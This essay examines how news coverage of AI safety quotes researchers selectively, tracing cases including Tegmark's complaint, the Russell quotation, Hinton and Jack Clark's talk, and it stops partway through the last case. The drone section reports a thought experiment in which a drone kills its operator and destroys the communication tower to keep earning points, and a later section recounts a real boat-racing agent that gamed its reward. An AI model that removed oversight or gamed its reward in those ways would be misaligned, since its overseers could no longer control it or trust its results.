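# Media Coverage of AI Safety Debates: Quotation, Disagreement and Closed Meetings

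## What the claim says and how it arose

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Newspapers have covered it regularly since 2014, and some people in the field dislike the coverage. They say that reporters quote scientists' most alarming or most dismissive remarks, so experts with modest differences appear to hold opposite views and begin to treat one another as if they did. Some organisers of AI safety meetings have kept reporters out for this reason. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a short version of the complaint in 2016.

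The newspapers were covering a worry about machines' goals. A machine has a goal in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has one: it behaves so as to hit something. If engineers built a system far better than people at attaining its goal, and that goal differed from what people want, the system would harm people without hating them, much as a dam builder floods an anthill. Tegmark uses both comparisons in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, and adds that such a system would need no robot body, because with an internet connection it could outsmart markets and pay or manipulate people to act for it. Tegmark, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a fourth author had already made the case in *The Independent* in May 2014. They wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", in a passage that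 the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reprints.

People who hold this view often speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent catastrophe. In 2014 most newspaper readers met the idea through a few remarks by famous people. In 2023 Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, hosted by the Center for AI Safety, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

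### Four remarks from 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, came first. On 2 August 2014 he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he took questions for an hour at an MIT aerospace symposium. Most were about space travel and one was about AI, according to a Mashable report excerpted in Payne's *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (2014). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) gives the AI answer at length. Musk guessed that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat, leaned towards some national or international oversight, and then said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Kedmey (2014) used the demon quote in the headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Live Science's headline used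 "biggest existential threat" without the "probably".

On 2 December 2014, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a BBC question about a new version of the system he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* later printed a fuller version, in which Hawking said just before the warning that the primitive forms of AI already in use "have proved very useful". The BBC paraphrased that sentence further down its article. The campaign group PauseAI still had the warning on its home page in 2026, without the sentence about usefulness.

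Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined the debate during a Reddit question-and-answer session in late January 2015, when a user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but "a few decades after that" their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He ended by agreeing with Musk and saying he didn't understand "why some people are not concerned". By March, Sherman (2015) was quoting only that last clause in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, without the timeline.

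Andrew Ng took the other side in February 2015. Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke to the site Fusion, whose article is now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. He compared working to stop AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted in some hundreds of years, he said, but nobody can work on that productively now, and evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away. He thought the effect of machines on jobs was the bigger worry. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng used a shorter form of the comparison on stage a year later.

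Some coverage presented these remarks as a dispute between famous outsiders and the people who build the systems. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) nicknamed Gates, Hawking and Musk the "A.I. Avengers" and set them against "genuine A.I. researchers". The Week's *Bill Gates* called Gates's view "contradictory" to that of Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher. The contrast had some basis. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how press statements by eminent people from other fields shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018 and influenced EU, British and American policy documents. Galanos also noted that AI experts were largely missing from the debate. But some AI researchers, including Russell, shared the worry, and a contrast between outsiders and experts doesn't account for them.

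### Tegmark's complaint

Tegmark first made a version of the claim in 2015, just after the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter on research priorities. By Tegmark's account, some outlets described the letter as "apocalyptic" within a day. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2015) listed eight ill-informed views that he said were nearly drowning out a sober research agenda. The first was "scaremongering". Tegmark wrote that fear raises advertising revenue and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot. The other views were mostly those of sceptics, for example that human-level AI is impossible or that machines have no goals. Tegmark did not yet claim in this essay that the coverage sets researchers against each other.

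Alexander (2015) came close to stating that idea in a blog post from May of the same year, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. The post objected that article after article quoted "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers", including Ng and Yann LeCun of Facebook, as proof that real experts were unworried. Alexander listed eminent researchers who were worried, but feared that competing lists would themselves suggest a feud. On Alexander's reading, both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban anything. The remaining dispute was over how soon the work had to begin. Alexander complained that reporters favoured reassuring quotes, whereas Tegmark complained that they favoured alarming ones. The two complaints are compatible, but a study that looked only for alarmist quotes would miss the bias Alexander described.

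The relevant version of the claim is from 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) records that Tegmark made the myths page to accompany a talk at that summer's Effective Altruism Global conference. Tegmark writes there that the media may have made the AI safety debate look more controversial than it is, because articles that use out-of-context quotes to proclaim doom can draw more clicks than balanced ones. He argues that two people who know each other's positions only from such quotes will probably overestimate how much they disagree. For example, a sceptic who has read about Gates only in a British tabloid may think Gates expects superintelligence soon. Someone worried about AI who knows only Ng's line about Mars may think Ng does not care about safety, "whereas in fact, he does"; Ng only expects advanced AI later and so puts nearer problems first.

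The page offers no data for any of this, and both readers are hypothetical. The hedge "It may be" applies only to the first sentence, and the rest is plain assertion. The Gates illustration is plausible, given what happened to the decades. Ng's case is harder to fit. In March 2015 someone on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI, posted his remark under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). The post included Ng's whole explanation about the distant future, which if anything made the remark sound more dismissive, so it only resembles the mistake Tegmark describes. Ng still disagreed with the worriers years later, writing in his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction.

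Tegmark is also a party to the debate. The 2014 article in *The Independent*, which Tegmark co-wrote, warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history", which is as quotable as anything Musk said. Musk gave $10 million for research to the institute of which Tegmark is president. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Tegmark reported with pleasure that Gates had called the resulting programme "absolutely fantastic". In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark (2015) publicly asked ITIF, a technology policy think tank, to refrain from "further attacks" on scientists who raise such concerns. A person who raises money for safety research gains when that research looks uncontroversial. This doesn't make the claim wrong, but it is a reason not to take Tegmark's word for how closely the two sides agree.

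Some sceptics also disliked the publicity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, complained in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) that claims of extreme danger confused the public and might lead "crazy people" to target researchers. He later came to share the worry and signed the 2023 statement. His complaint is only partial support because he blamed the claims themselves rather than how reporters chose among them.

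### From the complaint to a closed door

Tegmark's page stops at overestimated disagreement and recommends nothing about meetings. The institute had already acted, however. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), its January 2015 meeting admitted no media, so as to allow "candid and constructive discussions". To get from the complaint to that policy takes five premises:

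1. Reporters select unrepresentative or out-of-context quotes.
2. This selection makes apparent disagreement exceed actual disagreement.
3. The excess worsens relations or discussion among the people concerned.
4. Excluding reporters improves discussion.
5. The improvement is worth more than the openness it costs.

Here, an out-of-context quote is accurate but changes meaning because the surrounding words are missing. An unrepresentative quote is accurate and fairly presented, but more extreme than what the speaker or group usually says. The Gates quote, printed without its mention of decades, may be out of context. Ng's Mars quote, printed with its explanation, could at most be unrepresentative. Actual disagreement is how much researchers' views differ when someone asks them directly. Apparent disagreement is how much their views seem to differ to someone who knows them only from the news.

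Each premise can be true while the next is false. If reporters quoted only the most frightened sentence from everyone they interviewed, the selection would be bad, but the experts would all sound frightened and would seem to disagree less. Selective quotation makes disagreement look larger only if it shifts people's apparent views in different directions, or shifts some people's and not others'.

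Even if press coverage makes the gap between researchers' views look too wide, the researchers themselves may not be misled. Tegmark's inference applies to people who know each other only through the media, and many researchers have other ways of learning what their colleagues think. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) recounts a private dinner in November 2014 where people from Facebook, with LeCun present, tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about the dangers of AI. Two months later LeCun, a sceptic about those dangers, told Popular Science that Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", which suggests he was allowing for distortion in the coverage.

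Even if the coverage does sour relations, closing meetings may not help, since the harmful quotes may come from somewhere else. Musk's came from Twitter and an aerospace symposium, Hawking's from an interview about speech equipment, Gates's from Reddit and Ng's from an interview with a website. Barring reporters from every AI safety conference of those years would not have stopped any of them. Talking in private doesn't guarantee agreement either. Musk did not change his mind at the dinner, which stayed out of the press until Metz reported it in 2018. When the quarrel turned sour in 2017, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg criticized each other in public without a reporter selecting their remarks. Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live Facebook video, and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding was "limited".

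Finally, closing a meeting may improve the discussion and still do more harm than good. If company scientists and their critics settle privately on what counts as safe, people outside the room cannot check the reasoning, and some will suspect the worst. This matters less for a workshop on proofs than for a negotiation over rules that bind the public.

### What reporters may print

Shutting reporters out is the most restrictive of several ways to limit what they publish. The milder ways are agreements about attribution. In an invented example, Dana Ortiz, a researcher at Northlake AI, says at a meeting, "Our safety tests are two months behind."

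| Terms | What a reporter who heard it may publish |
| --- | --- |
| On the record | The sentence, with Ortiz's name |
| On background | The sentence, without the name and on agreed terms, perhaps as the words of "a researcher at an AI company" |
| Off the record | Nothing |
| Chatham House Rule | That someone said a company's safety tests were two months behind, but not who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else attended |
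| Embargo | Nothing before the agreed hour; after it, whatever the other terms allow |

The Chatham House Rule is named after the London policy institute Chatham House, and it binds everyone present, including any journalists. The institute uses it at only a small proportion of its meetings, according to its code of conduct for members. Enforcement rests on trust and on the threat of not inviting an offender back, according to Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule*. An organiser can apply the Rule with reporters in the room, or apply it and also bar reporters, as the institute did in Puerto Rico. When people speak more freely at a meeting that does both, the cause may be the absence of reporters or the promise of anonymity, and only the first would support barring reporters.

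## How a quotation is selected and what selection does to the apparent range of views

Before a researcher's remark reaches a reader, people choose the researcher, choose the sentence to quote, write a headline and share the article. Different people often do each of these, and they gain different things from doing so.

### Who chooses, and what they gain

Reporters and their editors mostly decide whom to approach. They benefit from sources who are well known, reply before the deadline or are sure to take the opposite side. Researchers also select themselves, because those who want attention for a cause are more likely to agree to an interview than those who want to get back to work. Galanos's finding that AI experts were largely missing from the early debate suggests that fame counted for more than expertise when sources were chosen. Reporters can also quote people without approaching them.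 Twitter is a common source of quotes in American political news, according to *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022), and tweets are already short enough to quote.

A reporter keeps a few sentences from an interview that may have lasted an hour. Speakers know this, and some prepare for it. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interviewer asked Stuart Russell about his best-known phrase at the time, that AI should be "provably aligned" with human values. Russell began his answer, "It's a deliberately provocative statement".

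Wording has a modest effect on which sentences get quoted. Tan, Peng and Smith (2018) measured this effect in *You are no Jack Kennedy*, using American presidential debates, where a full transcript exists and every newspaper chooses from the same material. They matched newspaper quotations from the week after each debate between 1980 and 2016 to the transcripts, and built about 14,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair contained one sentence from the most-quoted tenth of its debate and one from outside that tenth, similar in length and spoken by the same person within three turns. Two hundred online workers judged 25 pairs each and picked the much-quoted sentence 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A statistical classifier was right 66% of the time.

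The frequently quoted sentences had more negative words, used "I" more and "we" less, and differed more from what the speaker had just said. They also had more hedges than the other sentences and no more superlatives. This suggests that reporters don't simply look for the most extreme wording, but the evidence is limited because the study matched even a partial quotation to its whole sentence. A newspaper could print half a sentence without its "perhaps", and the study would still count the sentence as hedged.

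Tan and colleagues also cite an analysis by Clayman, who thought a line gets quoted if it fits the story, stands out and makes sense on its own. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars does all three. A careful answer full of conditions usually doesn't make sense on its own, so reporters may leave it out even when they have no wish to alarm anyone.

Outlets also quote different parts of the same speech. In *QUOTUS*, Niculae, Suen and colleagues (2015) matched 267,737 distinct quotes in 275 outlets to 2,274 speeches that Barack Obama gave between 2009 and 2014. They made a table of which outlets quoted which passages, hid some of the entries and tried to predict them from the rest. When a model used only a passage's popularity and how often an outlet quoted Obama in general, it was right in 8% of the cases where it expected an outlet to run a passage. A model that also used the pattern of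 each outlet's other choices was right in 25%, which suggests that outlets don't simply run the most newsworthy lines. Conservative outlets tended to quote from more negative paragraphs, which made Obama sound more negative to their readers.

Even the better model was wrong three times out of four when it predicted a quote, so outlets' leanings explain only part of what they print. Outlets covering AI may not have leanings of this kind at all. Presidential debates are also an imperfect guide to AI coverage because candidates speak in order to be quoted and anyone can check the transcript, whereas a researcher in an interview may be thinking aloud with only the reporter recording. Both studies compare sentences by the same speaker, so neither tests how reporters choose between researchers, which is probably where selection can widen the apparent range of views most.

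Editors usually write the headlines and gain readers from them. The website Upworthy commonly required its editors to propose 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen users and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 22,743 such trials from 2013 to 2015, of which 12,448 compared different headlines for one story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a negative word brought roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

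In headline trials at Upworthy, words associated with fear slightly lowered clicks, which does not fit Tegmark's explanation for the doom headlines, that "fear sells". Robertson and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Upworthy marketed itself as a positive outlet and used a style of headline that the BBC doesn't, so the result may not hold for science news. The trials also varied the words of headlines and did not compare quotations or the positions of experts. A headline that ridicules a worry can be as negative as one that expresses it, so a preference for negative words would not by itself favour the worried experts.

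The picture that runs with an interview matters too, and speakers have more say over it before the interview than after. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the interviewer agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic, because in 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters.

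After publication, readers, campaigners and other publications decide which quotes spread. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, where they have to consider their reputation and their group. They cite earlier work linking fear and anger to sharing. A frightening quote that loses a few clicks as a headline may therefore still spread widely on social media, and the people who share it may want to show which side they are on more than to inform anyone.

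### Five kinds of quotation

Complaints about the media tend to group together quotations that have different faults, and some that have none. Suppose Dana Ortiz, the invented researcher at Northlake AI, tells a reporter, "If we released the model today, people would get hurt. We won't, because our safety tests are two months behind."

| Kind of quotation | Example | What would put it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
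| Invented | "We're hiding the results," which Ortiz never said | A retraction |
| Out of context | "People would get hurt," without the condition, so that she seems to predict it | The rest of the sentence |
| Accurate but unrepresentative | "Some days I'd shut the company down," printed in full, from someone who nearly always defends the company | A note that she usually defends it, or a more typical remark |
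| Representative but incomplete | "Our safety tests are two months behind," without the news that the release is waiting for them | The missing fact |
| Representative yet provocative | "Most companies release models they haven't tested," which she says in every talk | Nothing, since the reporter has conveyed her view |

The distinction between an out-of-context quote and an incomplete one is the hardest to draw. One test is to restore the missing words and see whether they would change a reader's understanding of what the speaker claimed. If they would, the quote was out of context. If they would only add the speaker's reasons or what happens next, it was incomplete. Gates's line, printed without his mention of decades, is a borderline case because a reader may or may not assume that he meant soon.

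Ng's remark is hard to classify for a different reason. It was typical of him, since he repeated it and held much the same view years later. The remark was representative yet provocative as Fusion printed it, with his explanation. Without the explanation it is incomplete, because readers learn that Ng finds the worry silly but not how far off he thinks the danger is.

On the Future of Life Institute page, Tegmark in effect complains that Ng's joke, quoted alone, is out of context and misleads readers about whether Ng cares about safety. Whether that is fair depends on what "safety" covers. If it includes the faults of present-day systems, the joke is not about them, and readers would be wrong to infer indifference from it. If it means controlling machines far more capable than people, the joke conveys his position rather well, since he thought nobody could usefully work on that yet.

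A reporter could also use Ng's line as evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. If most of them held milder views, the line would be unrepresentative of the group, though still typical of Ng. Whether a disputed quote is representative therefore depends on whose view the article used it to show.

### The Russell interview

One of the institute's other complaints is easier to check, because both the original interview and the disputed quotation are available. In 2015 Quanta Magazine asked Russell about differences in human values. He began, "That's an intrinsic problem." One could say that machines should do nothing where values conflict, he said, but "That might be difficult." He thought engineers would have to build in value functions, which are formal statements of what a machine should aim for. Otherwise, a household robot that found the fridge empty and the children hungry might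 cook the cat.

A year later, the writer Adam Elkus used the interview in *How to Be Good* (Elkus, 2016), an opinion piece for Slate. He argued that Russell and others had forgotten a lesson from the social sciences, that intelligent machines always reflect the communities around them, and that the important question was therefore which humans should decide the values. Elkus mentioned psychologists' evidence that findings about Western subjects don't hold for everyone, and then wrote, "Not to fear, Russell counters." The piece then quoted Russell as saying that "machines should err on the side of doing nothing" where values conflict.

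In the interview, Russell says "You could say" just before that clause and "That might be difficult" just after it. The quotation starts after the first phrase and replaces the second with an ellipsis. It also omits his opening sentence about an intrinsic problem. These cuts make it an out-of-context quote in the strict sense, because they present an option that Russell had raised and doubted as his solution. To Slate's readers, he appeared to be saying not to worry about something he had called a problem. The verb "counters" also makes him appear to reply to an argument that Elkus made a year after the interview. More than 80% of the quotes in the data behind *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* are introduced by "say" or "tell".

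The institute replied within a week. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, accused Elkus of using snippets out of context and wrote that he "essentially fabricates a position". Conn's evidence was a talk at CERN that January, in which Russell listed differences between individuals and cultures among the obvious difficulties. The missing phrases from Quanta would have been better evidence, but Conn doesn't mention them. "Fabricates" is too strong for the quotation, since the words are all Russell's, but it comes closer to describing what Elkus wrote around it.

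Conn wasn't entirely careful either. She wrote that Elkus suggested Russell, as a "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientist", had no right to be working on the problem. Matt Scherer, who writes the blog Law and AI, quoted Elkus's wording in *Too smart for our own good?*, a response that the Future of Life Institute republished. In that quotation, Elkus asks whether such people should have "the right to determine how the machine encodes and develops human values". Questioning whether someone should settle the matter for everybody else doesn't deny their right to work on it.

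Elkus's main argument doesn't depend on the bad quotation. The history he gave was of expert systems, programs into which engineers translated a specialist's knowledge as rules. People in that period were already asking what a machine knows and whether it can know what we know, as the Slate piece points out, and in 1985 Steve Woolgar urged fellow sociologists to study machines. Elkus ends the essay by asking who should have the social, political and economic power to make AI obey their values, a question he thought no amount of data could answer. Russell said little about power in the Quanta interview, but he did say that he saw no way around "a values industry". Elkus's question is a better response to that remark than to the one about doing nothing.

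Scherer said the quotations were out-of-context snippets and the arguments built on them were straw men, but thought Elkus had made some good points about who gets to decide. Scherer noted that people with religious or individualist outlooks were largely absent from AI safety conferences. His impression was that the two men probably disagreed less than Elkus believed.

This looks like a case of what Tegmark described, but it came about differently. Quanta had published Russell's whole answer (in an interview it describes as edited and condensed), so the press had not kept his position from Elkus. Elkus, or possibly an editor at Slate, cut the answer. An opinion writer gains from a clear opponent, and Russell would have been less useful as one if the quotation had shown him admitting the problem.

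Slate partly remedied this two days after the essay by publishing its own interview with Russell, *Digital Genies* (Brogan, 2016). Conn thought the interview explained Russell's research reasonably well, but added that scientists rarely get such a chance and that doubts remain even when they do. The Association for Psychological Science still reprinted four paragraphs of the essay, including the truncated quotation, on a page that collects press mentions of its members. Years later, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell was still answering much the same objection, replying that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine.

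### How accurate quotes can widen the gap

A reporter can make two groups look much further apart than they are by quoting only the members of each whose views are furthest from the other group's, even if every quotation is accurate and fair.

Suppose researchers fall into two camps, sceptics and worriers, and their views lie on a single scale from unworried to very worried. Views in each camp follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of members are within 1 unit of their camp's average. The two averages are 1 unit apart. The camps overlap so much that a randomly chosen sceptic would be more worried than a randomly chosen worrier about 24% of the time.

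Now a reporter considers *n* people on each side and quotes the most worried of the worriers and the least worried of the sceptics. Let *E* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the quoted worrier will be *E* units above the worriers' average and, because the distribution is symmetrical, the quoted sceptic will be *E* units below the sceptics' average. The expected gap between the two people quoted is therefore 1 + 2*E*.

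| People on each side | *E* | Expected gap in the article | Expected gap if the camps had the same average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

If a reporter quotes the most extreme of five people on each side, the quoted disagreement is more than three times the difference between the two sides' averages. Choosing the more extreme of just two people on each side already doubles the difference. As the last column shows, two groups with identical views would seem to be 3.7 units apart if a reporter labelled them as camps and quoted opposite extremes from 20 people on each side. The gap grows with the number of people to choose from, so a field that gains members can look more divided even if no one changes their mind.

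Choosing which sentences to quote adds to the effect of choosing which people to quote. If each person's remarks vary around their real view with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reporter keeps the most extreme of ten, each side moves outward by about another 0.77 units, and the gap with five people on each side rises from 3.3 to about 4.9. These quotes would be unrepresentative of the speakers as well as of the camps.

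The exact figures depend on some generous assumptions. The arithmetic treats views as points on one line, although researchers disagree separately about dates, probabilities and remedies. It also assumes that they form their views independently, that the reporter knows who is most extreme, and that this person will talk. Real distributions may be lopsided, and an estimate of the probability of catastrophe can't go above 100%.

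The direction of selection matters more than the exact figures. If the reporter quoted the most worried member of each camp, the expected gap would stay at 1. If the reporter quoted the most worried member of the worried camp and a typical sceptic, the gap would be about 2.2 with five people in each camp. The large gaps arise only when a reporter wants opposite extremes, as someone writing up a debate does, but someone writing about a single warning may not.

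The example also assumes that readers take each quoted person as typical of a camp. This is the assumption a reporter can most easily change, which is why quoting people with extreme views can still be good reporting. Sometimes the range of views is itself newsworthy, because readers want to know whether any serious researcher expects disaster or thinks the idea is nonsense. A person with an extreme view may also have power. If the head of an AI company is less worried than everyone else in the field, that person's view still decides what the company releases, and an average of other people's opinions would be a poor substitute for it. A lone dissenter may also have important information, so an engineer who says that a company skipped a test is worth quoting even if the engineer's views aren't typical.

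In all of these cases, a sentence or two about the people who weren't quoted would prevent most of the harm. A reporter who spoke to 40 people could quote the two furthest apart, then add that most of the others fell between them and that several people labelled sceptics were more worried than some of those labelled worriers.

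## Six AI quotations traced from speaker to headline

Between 2015 and 2026, six remarks or documents about the dangers of AI led to public arguments over what someone had said and who had twisted it. Tracing them can show who picked the provocative words each time and whether a reporter was responsible. All six are famous, which makes them easy to trace but a poor sample for judging how common any kind of quotation is, since nobody keeps a list of the forgotten interviews that reporters quoted fairly.

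### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly about progress in the field and the good it could do. Its darkest passages are a recommendation for research on how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and the statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

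CNET ran a headline about experts signing a letter to protect mankind from machines, and the BBC ran one about experts pledging to rein in AI research. The BBC's was nearly the opposite of the truth, because the signatories wanted more research of a particular kind. Both headlines were paraphrases, not misquotations, but the letter doesn't support either one.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked this coverage within days. It said that neither outlet had quoted any of the researchers who helped write the letter, and that hurried reporters needed only a frightening headline and old remarks from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. It said of such journalists, "They are lying to you."

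Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, complained to the article's writer that the popular press went for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence". He said one could worry about an AI takeover, "but it's not that big of a worry for us", and thought "a few people" should work on defining the problem. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing except superintelligence. The writer concluded that the institute wanted researchers to explore the question, "though not with any particular urgency".

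Musk then announced his $10 million donation to the institute. Popular Science added an update admitting that the article had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". The magazine also suggested that the writer might only have underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is", and predicted that journalists would now have another bombshell quote from someone who wasn't an AI researcher.

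Selman's remark was accurate, and the article gave plenty of his reasoning, but the writer used it to show what the institute thought when it was unrepresentative. There was a warning sign before the donation, as the article mentions that the research document accompanying the letter had a section on superintelligence. So within a week, some readers had read that AI experts wanted to restrain their own field, and others that the organisers weren't especially worried. Alexander complained about the second mistake a few months later, when he objected to reporters who relied on reassuring experts. Both mistakes would make the two sides look further apart than they were. This fits Tegmark's claim reasonably well, except that the worst distortion was in paraphrases, not quotes.

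### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles. The drone scored points for destroying missiles, but missed out on them whenever a human operator forbade an attack. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said that when the trainers took away points for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

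The society's own staff made this story public by including it in a written summary of the conference, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. Reporters found the summary at the start of June. Vice's headline, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, included the fact that the test was simulated, but only at the end.

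An Air Force spokeswoman told Insider that the service had not run such a simulation and that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context". Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He explained that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and said, "We've never run that experiment". He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The society added his explanation to its summary, and Vice changed its headline to say that he had misspoken.

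The reporters accurately quoted Hamilton, who had described an imaginary test as a real one, so "out of context" is the wrong description. The summary already quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and a longer quotation would only have made the false part more convincing. The reporters' mistake was to publish before checking. The Air Force denied the story almost at once, so a phone call would probably have been enough.

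The thought experiment is sensible. A system that earns points for one thing has an incentive to remove whatever stops it from earning them, and removing the operator is an extreme way to do that. Hamilton could have made the same argument by introducing the scenario with "imagine". The episode has little to do with disagreement among researchers. At most, it gave people who already thought the worry was silly an example of a scare story that collapsed in a day.

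### Hinton's reason for leaving Google

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI and spent the last decade of his career at Google. On 1 May 2023, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton had resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Metz, who had earlier described Musk's 2014 dinner with the people from Facebook, also wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit.

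Hinton replied on Twitter the same day, writing that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google." He said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and added, "Google has acted very responsibly."

The difference is narrow. When a person waits until he has resigned to criticise companies in general, including his own, a reader could easily conclude, without any misquotation, that he has a complaint against his employer. Metz also reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, when competition from Microsoft sped everything up. The tweet praised Google without that time limit. The article was at worst representative but incomplete, because it lacked a plain statement that Hinton had no quarrel with Google.

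Here a reporter did make the choice, and it exaggerated a conflict between a scientist and a company, but it did not mislead anyone about Hinton's views on AI. His correction was also quick and successful. Three years later, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left "specifically so he could speak freely about risk", which matches Hinton's own account. A scientist with fewer readers might have found the implication harder to correct.

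### Casey Newton's two camps

The technology journalist Casey Newton attended the first Curve, an AI conference held in Berkeley, California, in November 2024. In December he wrote about it in his newsletter, Platformer, in a column called *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He sided with the second group and argued that the first was taking comfort in the technology's failures while its abilities grew.

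Newton's main example of the first camp was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that systems like ChatGPT are unreliable and that making them larger won't fix this. Marcus replied, with good reason, that Newton had distorted his position. In May 2023 Marcus had sat beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a US Senate hearing and asked for regulation of AI, and in 2024 he had published a book about the harm AI could do. Edward Ongweso Jr., a critic of the technology industry, wrote a ruder answer titled *The phony comforts of useful idiots*. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, responded with a longer list of kinds of sceptic.

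The two camps' slogans are not opposites. If a hospital buys a system that recommends drug doses and is wrong one time in 50, the system "sucks" and is dangerous for that reason. Marcus holds roughly this view about much of the industry's output, so he belongs in both camps or in neither, but under Newton's labels he can only be counted as someone who thinks there is nothing to fear.

Of the six cases, this is the one where a journalist most clearly made experts look further apart than they were, but it doesn't match Tegmark's account very well. The provocative words were Newton's own, so there was no quotation to take out of context. He was also writing as a columnist with an opinion to defend, and he simplified the debate even though he had just spent a weekend in the same building as the people he was writing about.

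### Jack Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former journalist, gave a talk at The Curve in October 2025. He began by describing a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. He said people now are like that child, except that when they turn on the light, the shapes turn out to be real creatures. He called an AI system "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

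Clark gave an example from his time at OpenAI, where researchers in 2016 trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to drive in circles, on fire, hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finishing the race. Unlike Colonel Hamilton's story, which involves the same mechanism, this actually happened. Clark also told the audience that he was both optimistic about the technology and afraid of it.

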